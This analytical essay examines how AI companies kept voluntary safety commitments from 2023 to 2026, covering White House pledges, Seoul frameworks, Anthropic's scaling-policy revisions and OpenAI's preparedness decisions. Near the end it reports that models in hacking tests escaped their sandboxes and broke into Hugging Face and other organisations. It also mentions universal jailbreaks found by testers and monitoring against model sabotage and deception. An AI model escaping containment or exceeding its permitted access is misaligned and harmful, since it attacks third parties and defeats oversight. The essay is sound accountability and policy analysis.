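In 2023 the United States had no law on how AI companies should test or guard their models, so President Joe Biden's administration asked the companies for promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments on 21 July 2023 (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). On 12 September the White House (2023) announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

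*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House's full text of the commitments, contains no deadlines. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

| Commitment | What the company promises | Closest kind of pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts try to make models do harm, before major releases | Control-dependent, and a pledge to build a testing regime |
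| 2. Information sharing | Join or create a forum on risks and safety practice | Kept by decision |
| 3. Security of model weights | Limit access, store the weights safely, detect insider threats | Control-dependent |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes, or extend existing ones to AI | Kept by decision |
| 5. Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-made sound and images | Pledge to build controls |
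| 6. Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and test results | Kept by decision, once the tests exist |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Fund work on bias, privacy and safety | Kept by decision |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI for problems such as cancer and climate change | Kept by decision |

Some of these labels are debatable, since even a bounty scheme needs someone to read the reports. The third commitment, to protect model weights, is the clearest case of a pledge that depends on controls. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model. To protect them, a company has to limit what every engineer with access, every contractor, and any intruder with a stolen password can do.

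The July text also covered less than it seemed to, because where it mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company whose next model only matched GPT-4 did not have to red-team it. Under that wording, Adobe might never have had to test a model. The September version instead set the threshold at the signatory's own most advanced model, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

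### Scoring sixteen companies

The White House set up no system for checking progress, so outsiders had to ask the companies. MIT Technology Review wrote to the first seven signatories a year after they signed, and all but Inflection replied. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute at New York University, published emails in which its staff asked Amazon's press office in December 2024 for a statement on what the company had done.

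Wang and colleagues made the most systematic check. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and scored all 16 companies on each. Two authors scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 363 of them, about 76%, and then all four authors discussed the rest. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports, so each company had some control over its own score.

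OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%). The average was 52% in the journal's abstract and 53% in the body of the paper. The difference seems to come mostly from Palantir. In the detailed tables, it gets full marks by default for guarding model weights because the authors knew of no frontier models it had developed.

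Model weight security had the lowest average score, at 17%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned eight of the 48 points available to all 16 companies, and the other 11 scored zero. If Palantir receives its default points, ten companies score zero and the average rises to 23%.

The scores partly fit the expectation that companies do worst on promises that depend on controls. They averaged 35% on red-teaming and 17% on weight security, but 53% to 64% on information sharing, public reporting and research on societal risks. However, they averaged only 34% on outside reporting of flaws, and eight companies scored zero, though any of their chief executives could have ordered a bounty scheme. Secrecy probably does not explain the lack of one, because a bounty scheme has to be publicized to attract anyone.

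### What a zero means

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document good enough to show that the company had kept that part of its promise. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work but published too little about it. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish what they did.

Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point for internal red-teaming, because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Adobe was also denied the point for this reason, although it had described red-teaming its image generator, Firefly. Both companies were clearly doing some testing, but an outsider could not tell whether it was the testing they had promised.

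Security is especially hard to prove in public. If a company publishes a list of who can access its model weights, spies learn whom to bribe. If it explains what triggers its alerts for insider threats, a dishonest engineer can avoid triggering them. Even a long period without a known theft is weak evidence of good security, because a company with poor monitoring might not notice a theft.

Companies can still disclose some of their security controls. OpenAI described a service that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights, and Anthropic's published policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme. Wang and colleagues argue that other companies could probably disclose as much without helping thieves. That seems right, but such statements show only that a company says it has a control. Someone would have to examine the access records under a duty of confidentiality, as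 accountants do with company books, to find out whether the control operates.

The low security score is therefore weaker evidence of broken promises than it looks. Security is the commitment that depends most on controls, but it is also the one where disclosure is riskiest. A developer could score low because it lacks the controls or because it keeps them secret, and the rubric cannot distinguish between the two.

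### What a one means

Points can also be misleading. Marking AI content had the highest average score, 92%, but half of the companies received full marks by default because they had no flagship model that produced sound or pictures. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%. Without this commitment, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%.

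All 16 companies also received a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The authors found no clear evidence that members shared information about risks through the consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models.

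Assessors can also disagree about whether a company has earned a point. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with a bounty programme that covered problems with its models. In mid-2024 the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that the programme excluded such problems, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Wang and colleagues cite a document from 2023, so either they or Stein-Perlman probably misread the programme's scope, though OpenAI may have changed it between the two checks.

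Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounty programs that excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. He also said Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but it is not the test Meta had promised to pay "significant attention" to.

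A company can also carry out a test badly. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that the launch party was planned before anyone knew whether the model was safe. A rubric based on the company's own documents would still record that the tests took place.

### Early and late signatories

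The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, those that signed in September averaged 45%, and Apple, which signed a year later, scored 13%. Apple had only five months before the scoring ended. The two earlier groups had more than 15 months, so the July group's extra seven weeks can hardly explain its 24-point lead.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House approached the leading developers first, and these companies already had red teams and safety researchers and regularly published reports on their models. In von Stein's terms, the commitments may have screened companies more than they constrained them.

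Inflection's score supports this explanation. The company signed on the first day but scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI. The other six early signatories averaged 74%, and they were the only signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety at the leading developers. So the date of signing mostly separates large frontier developers from the other signatories. Forum membership also earned points directly, because it counted as evidence of information sharing.

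None of this shows how much the commitments changed what companies did. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies also report this to advertise their models. Such points are weak evidence that a promise had an effect, because the companies might have done the same without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the same argument about compliance with treaties that require little change.

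### A fifth of the computing power

In the same month as the first White House commitments, OpenAI publicly promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "Superalignment" team over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

OpenAI's leaders could keep this promise without inspectors or new technology. They decided which teams used the company's processors, so they only had to approve the team's requests.

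The team never received the promised computing power, according to people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. According to Quartz's summary of his report, OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors, and the team's allocation never came close to 20%. Days before Kahn's report, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the team's work would become part of broader research at the company. Two years later, according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team's share had been about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

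These percentages may understate how much of the pledge OpenAI met, because it had promised 20% of the computing power it held in July 2023 and its supply was growing. For example, if it had 100,000 processors then and 500,000 a year later, the 20,000 it owed the team would be only 4% of the later total. The pledge also covered four years, so OpenAI could have provided most of the computing power near the end. A small share in the first ten months therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as worded, although it could hardly provide the rest after dissolving the team.

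At the start of August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. He presented this as the promise made in July 2023, but it no longer mentioned the computing resources OpenAI had secured by a certain date. "Safety efforts" could also include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which the company needed to do anyway. OpenAI published no accounts of its computing use that would let outsiders check either version.

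The reports rest largely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have left the company on bad terms. If they are right, this is one of the clearest cases of an AI developer choosing not to keep a pledge. The leaders knew about the requests and could have granted them even though processors were scarce. They chose not to because the company's products also needed the processors.

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest score of the 16 companies for conduct up to the end of that same year. They also gave it the point for advancing AI safety research, citing its published safety framework. This followed their rules, which excluded press reports for all companies. But a company can publish a framework while denying a research team the resources it needs, and their method would detect only the framework.

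### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which had a deadline, unlike the previous set of promises. Four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

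The simplest pledge to build controls is a pledge to publish a framework, which a company's leaders can keep by having a document written. The leaders can also decide not to release a dangerous model, but only if their staff can measure the danger.

| Framework first published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Summer 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| Early February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon |
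| Draft in February 2025, final version in August | xAI |
| During 2025 | Nvidia |
| None by late 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

At least ten of the 20 companies had a finished framework by the deadline. Three of those ten had published theirs before making the commitment, so it could have prompted at most seven. Five of the frameworks were published in the two weeks before leaders met in Paris. As with Ukraine's uranium in 2012, an approaching summit seems to have made people finish work that might otherwise have waited.

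xAI was late by its own standard as well as the summit's. Its February document was a draft, and it said it would publish a revised version within three months. It took six.

The companies that published no framework suffered no visible penalty. For some, the commitment may never have meant much. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, and was unlikely to build one of the world's most powerful models. The list of companies without a framework also depends on what counts as one. Large companies such as IBM publish general policies on AI governance, but a general policy without capability thresholds would not meet the promise.

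### The Chinese signatories

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published a framework. Twelve of the other 17 signatories had published one.

Chinese companies did have other controls. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. A national standard issued in April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk. But these rules mostly concern content, discrimination and ordinary security, and include little on the catastrophic risks that the Seoul signatories promised to address. A Chinese developer could therefore test its models extensively without having set any of the thresholds it had promised.

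Seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, also signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills but has not published the results, so outsiders have even less information than they get from an American company that publishes a weak report.

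In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a template framework for other developers to adopt, which made lack of expertise a less convincing excuse. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a release, with suggested tests for biological risks. Zhipu could have adapted it in weeks. The most likely reason it and the others did not is that nobody they depended on asked them to. Chinese regulators did not require a framework, and the governments that ran the Seoul summit had no licence or contract to withhold.

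### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, assessed the text of the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each framework on every criterion, with supporting quotations and suggested improvements.

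Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic had scored 80% against the White House commitments, but that score, from Wang and colleagues, measured whether companies had shown that they did what they promised in 2023. The scores from Stelling and colleagues instead measure how companies' written policies compare with a demanding ideal. Siméon Campos, a member of the SaferAI team, was also the lead author of that ideal, so a company could fairly object that SaferAI had both set the standard and graded companies against it.

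This objection applies less to the comparison between companies. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best score any company had achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

| Area | Best practice among peers | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
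| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result. Risk treatment covers the protections a company applies, such as filters and security. The combined score probably overstates what one company could easily achieve, because it uses the highest of 12 marks on each criterion and so includes cases where the markers were generous. Some good practices may also be expensive to run together.

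The low scores help to distinguish what companies cannot yet do from what they choose not to do. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to estimate the probability that a new model will help someone build a biological weapon. Even the best practice on risk analysis scores only 39%, which suggests that the whole industry lacks the knowledge. Companies have much less excuse on governance, because banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and a developer can hire them without solving any scientific problem. Yet the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for its risk executive, so the role is evidently workable at an AI company.

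A few companies may have such people without mentioning them in the framework. The researchers warn that documents may not reflect practice. They also note that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

### Promises that are hard to break

Vague wording is the main limit on using the frameworks as evidence of compliance. Many companies write that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or that they will act "as appropriate". Often they don't say who makes the final decision. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

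Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model gives a biology student useful help with a dangerous virus. If the company's framework promises to delay release whenever a model shows this ability on a particular test, outsiders can later ask whether the model did so and whether the company waited. If the framework says only that the company may consider a delay where the risk is severe, managers can keep that promise by discussing the result briefly and still release the model the same day.

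Companies have some good reasons for such wording. They are writing about abilities that models do not have yet, and a rigid rule could force them to stop over a badly designed test. A company that admits it has not worked out how to contain an uncontrollable model is more honest than one that claims to have the answer. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks describe research directions in this area rather than finished protections. But companies could still have named the person who decides and later explained what that person decided.

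Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors. If every company accepts whatever its rivals already accept, they can all lower their standards without breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already become weaker in later versions, without a clear explanation. A record of changes would help readers tell whether a company changed a rule because it had learned something or because the rule was inconvenient.

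Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Publishing one is therefore no longer evidence of voluntary restraint by those companies. The law also gives them a reason to remove firm promises from their frameworks, because a company is harder to fine when it has only said it might consider doing something.

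### What a published document shows

A published framework shows that a company has declared its controls and, if the rules bind its staff, enacted them. It does not show that anyone runs the tests on time or that a test result has ever delayed a launch. Similarly, an X in a state's 1540 matrix records a law that the state may have no prosecutor to enforce.

Publishing a commitment is most useful when the text is specific enough for someone to prove that the company broke it. An employee who knows that a test did not take place can point to the sentence that promised it, and a regulator can ask for the result. The most informative parts of a framework are therefore often administrative details, such as which office can stop a release, by what date it must see the test results, and whether it reports to the person in charge of sales.

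## AI developers' own safety frameworks put to the test, 2023 to 2026

Most frontier safety frameworks rest on a conditional promise. A developer names an ability that its models do not yet have, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and promises to have certain protections in place before it trains or releases a model with that ability. Anthropic (2026) calls this an "if-then" commitment. Its own policy dates from September 2023, a few months before OpenAI's. Neither company could break its promise until its models approached the named abilities. In 2025 and 2026, models at both companies reached those abilities, or came so close that the companies could not rule it out, and the promises took effect.

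### When the model arrives before the controls

China's missile pledge applied from the day China made it, so the lack of a control list mattered immediately. A conditional promise gives a developer time, so the developer can honestly make one before it has built the protections or even knows exactly what they should be. Anthropic described its lower levels of protection in detail but left the higher ones "largely undefined", hoping to fill them in as it learned more. Stelling and colleagues found that other developers also tend to promise to develop protections instead of specifying them in advance.

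Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that passes a biological weapons test until it has built filters and secured the model's weights. It expects a model to pass in twelve months, and its engineers need nine months to build the protections, so the promise looks easy to keep. But if a model passes in month six, the protections are still three months away. The developer can wait, or it can release the model anyway and break its promise. It can also decide that the test was inconclusive and the model has not really reached the threshold, or amend the framework so that its existing protections are enough. Either of these last two choices may be honest, because tests are often poor and early drafts of a framework contain mistakes, but a developer that simply didn't want to wait would do the same things.

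Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against an ideal that is stricter on this point. Under that ideal, thresholds should include a safety margin, because abilities can appear unexpectedly, and the developer should commit to pausing development or deployment until the protections are ready.

A commitment to pause lets a developer's leadership keep a pledge that would otherwise depend on controls that do not yet exist. If the developer releases a model before the protections are ready, it cannot claim that it was unable to comply. It still needs, from the start, tests good enough to show what the model can do and a secure place to run them. Holding back a release does not prevent a model from causing harm while the company is testing it.

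### Anthropic's third safety level

Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. At the time, its models needed only ASL-2. ASL-3's filters and monitoring were mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons.

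Thirteen months later, ASL-3 was still largely a plan. In October 2024, Anthropic gave a "non-binding" description of four layers of protection on the page where it records changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It would vet partners who needed looser restrictions. Classifiers, models that read requests and answers as they appear, would block dangerous ones. Slower checks would look for threats the classifiers had missed, and staff would respond quickly to newly discovered jailbreaks. To protect the model weights, Anthropic planned to require several people's approval for access and to plant decoy copies to expose intruders. It said many of the security measures were already in place.

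In the same update, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of its own policy during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some specified test tasks without amending the policy, though the policy arguably required an amendment. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In one area, it did not design its tests to establish a promised safety margin, because its techniques could not predict that margin with confidence.

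Anthropic was unable to provide the missing margin because it did not know how to make the measurement it had promised. The other lapses were small, and a company that cared only about appearances would probably not have volunteered them. But Anthropic dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. It also decided that early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own would lead to more testing but would no longer automatically trigger stricter protections.

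On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote about which attackers its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all insiders working for a foreign state, and sophisticated insiders working for themselves. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold.

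Anthropic kept its central promise, because the protections were in place when the model came out. They included the classifiers it had described seven months earlier. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop them, which is plausible given that sequence.

The footnote makes the security half of the promise harder to judge, because an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic corrected a mistake in the standard or lowered the standard to fit the security it had. The standard had required Anthropic to stop an engineer with access to the weights who took a bribe from a moderately skilled foreign intelligence service, and the footnote removed that requirement. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps no private company can reliably stop such a person. But Anthropic could have reached that conclusion in October 2024, when the standard was still months from applying.

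### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic kept a smaller promise in early 2026. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published a report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February. It had concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked.

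Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, which had committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate protections, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic gave several reasons. It could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood in Washington had shifted towards competitiveness. Later models would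 also need some protections that no company could provide alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

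The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will wait until its own are as good. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

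If Anthropic built a model that could do the work of a large research team while a rival with weaker protections was three months behind, the first policy would have required Anthropic to stop until its own protections were adequate. Under version 3.0, neither condition for delay would apply, so Anthropic could go ahead if it explained its reasoning in a published Risk Report. If its case depended heavily on the risk that rivals would create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, would also have to approve the report.

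Critics can reply that a promise to pause was most valuable in this situation, because a company needs no promise to be careful when it is far ahead or when everyone else is being careful. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported a broader complaint by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause while publicly suggesting they were open to pausing.

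Inability explains only part of Anthropic's change. The company could not build some future protections alone, but it could always have stopped training, and its original policy promised a pause if the protections were not ready. Anthropic's main argument is that keeping the promise might do more harm than breaking it. That may be right, but it means the company chose not to keep the promise. A long pause would also have been extremely expensive, so the company's reasoning and its commercial interest both favored the change, and outsiders cannot tell how much each influenced the decision.

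In Anthropic's favour, it changed the promise openly and, by its own account, before the situation it feared had arisen. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The change was more like a state withdrawing from a treaty than secretly violating it, but anyone who had relied on the policy for two and a half years now had a much weaker assurance.

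Version 3.0 also added duties that are easier to check. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, let staff report breaches anonymously, and commission a third-party review about once a year. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will grade in public, though it says these "are not hard commitments". By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of them by launching some ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It had also replaced the security goal with more detailed ones, which will be a better test because launching a project is a modest achievement.

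The contents page of the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions since 24 February, compared with four in the previous 29 months. Such frequent revision makes it harder to know which promise applies to a given model, though Anthropic publishes the old texts and marks many of the changes, which is how outsiders know about the insider footnote.

### California and GPT-5.3-Codex

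OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main risk levels, High and Critical. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had promised not to release a model rated High without first putting protections in place. That month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out.

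OpenAI had controls in place against misuse by customers. It monitored conversations, suspended or restricted suspicious accounts, and required some users to verify their identity. Testers still found six complete universal jailbreaks, which defeat a protection across many different requests, in 1,375 hours of searching. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged that the layers of protection were sufficient together.

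OpenAI's framework calls for measures to stop a highly capable model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work when they use it heavily inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these measures and had therefore broken California law.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), it applies to AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that these companies must also not make misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Each company, rather than the state, decides what goes into its framework, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty if the company breaks it.

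OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra protections were necessary only when a model combined High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that a reader could take it to require protections for any model with High cyber ability in internal use. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

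OpenAI's system card contains evidence against the company's defence. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It also reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model make new findings in difficult cybersecurity work after "tens of hours of analysis". This does not prove that the model could carry out a long plan unsupervised, which is different from working for a long time on one technical problem. But it makes the lack of a proper test more serious, since the whole exemption depended on whether the model had that ability.

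OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but it checked their activity only afterwards. It wrote in the system card that a formal report on internal risks would need to show that harm could be prevented, and that this kind of monitoring could not do that. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI released the model knowing that a promised control was missing.

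California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan's follow-up in July reported no ruling or fine. Stelling and colleagues had noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a company breaking its own framework, and the case has not yet settled that question. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that the law requires little, since a company may choose its own plan and change it when necessary. OpenAI could have corrected the sentence before the launch, and the only downside would have been an argument about whether it was weakening its promise.

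### Agents outside their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally make them refuse. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, provided that it can't reach real systems. The models got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test.

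The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it had "failed to confirm" that the environment was isolated. OpenAI had a written description of a secure test but had not established that the security worked. The isolation failed, and the outside party on the receiving end was the first to notice.

OpenAI explained some of the gaps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). It had focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its main training runs, which it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Some of the faults it described fixing are familiar from ordinary computer security, including shared services that might be vulnerable and accounts with more access than they needed.

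Other developers had similar failures. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts within days. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the Anthropic cases dated back to April and that the company blamed misconfigured evaluations. In its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

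Most of the promises in the frameworks concerned what customers or thieves might do with a finished model. In these incidents, the harm came earlier, during the tests meant to show whether the protections were necessary. A developer could therefore keep every promise about release and still let a model attack a third party's computers.

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then gradually restored the work. It now requires stronger isolation, tests the barriers against simulated attacks, and monitors all training and evaluation involving tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident.

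OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are then supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. If those actions had been spread evenly over ten hours, about 1,700 would still have taken place during an hour's delay. This is far better than finding out days later, but the isolation still has to prevent most of the harm.

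OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which is more than a company acting only for appearance would have spent.

The law played almost no part in this. KQED reported that SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days only if they injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the requirement excludes safety evaluations of this kind. OpenAI disclosed the July incident voluntarily. In August it called for strengthening the law, which it had lobbied against the year before. An expert told Fortune that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

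### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

OpenAI makes a stronger promise in its framework for models that reach the Critical level. It undertakes to "halt further development" until it has specified protections and security standards good enough for that level (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, broadly, it can attack many well-defended systems by itself, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

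Several experts thought the July models already met this definition. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about it and said that it was conducting a review. Johnston thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, but acknowledged that it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and that the July attack might not qualify. He also noted that the models had reportedly worked independently for days. In February, OpenAI had argued in its defence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but it could no longer make that argument for the new models.

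OpenAI then had to keep the promise for Astra, a separate model that it said had played no part in the July attack. The dates from late August onwards come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and news reports.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Says it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | Announces that it has paused some training for two weeks, and is holding back Astra work that does not meet new security requirements |
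| 28 August | Restarts its largest planned training run |
| 1 September | Designates Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Begins releasing Astra to selected organisations |
| By 25 September | Pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September | Has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to press reports |

Fortune (2026) described the August announcement as the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons. The two-week pause covered one stage of training, reinforcement learning, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Some Astra training and evaluation continued because it met the new requirements, while a "significant number" of other Astra workloads waited until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems.

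Whether this kept the promise depends on what "halt" and "specified" mean. On a strict reading, OpenAI had to stop all development of Astra, and it didn't. But the halt was to last only until OpenAI had *specified* adequate standards, so on a literal reading the company could resume once it had written them down, even if no one had implemented them. OpenAI's conduct fell between these readings, since it let work continue only where it had put the new requirements into practice. This was sensible and stricter than the literal wording. OpenAI also acted on a suspicion, more than three weeks before it formally designated the model.

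The framework is meant to ensure that protections are ready before a dangerous ability appears, but OpenAI was still writing its security requirements when the ability had probably arrived. It also began rewriting the framework that month. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that models were approaching or reaching thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. The revision may well make the framework stronger, because the old version did not adequately cover training and testing. But OpenAI was changing its own standard just as that standard began to apply, as Anthropic had done with its footnote.

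It is also unclear how much the written promise influenced OpenAI. By August the company had received the letter from the state attorneys general. Members of Congress had introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, after the attack, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Any company in that position might have paused some work, with or without a framework. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but the incident had given it strong reasons of its own to repair its systems.

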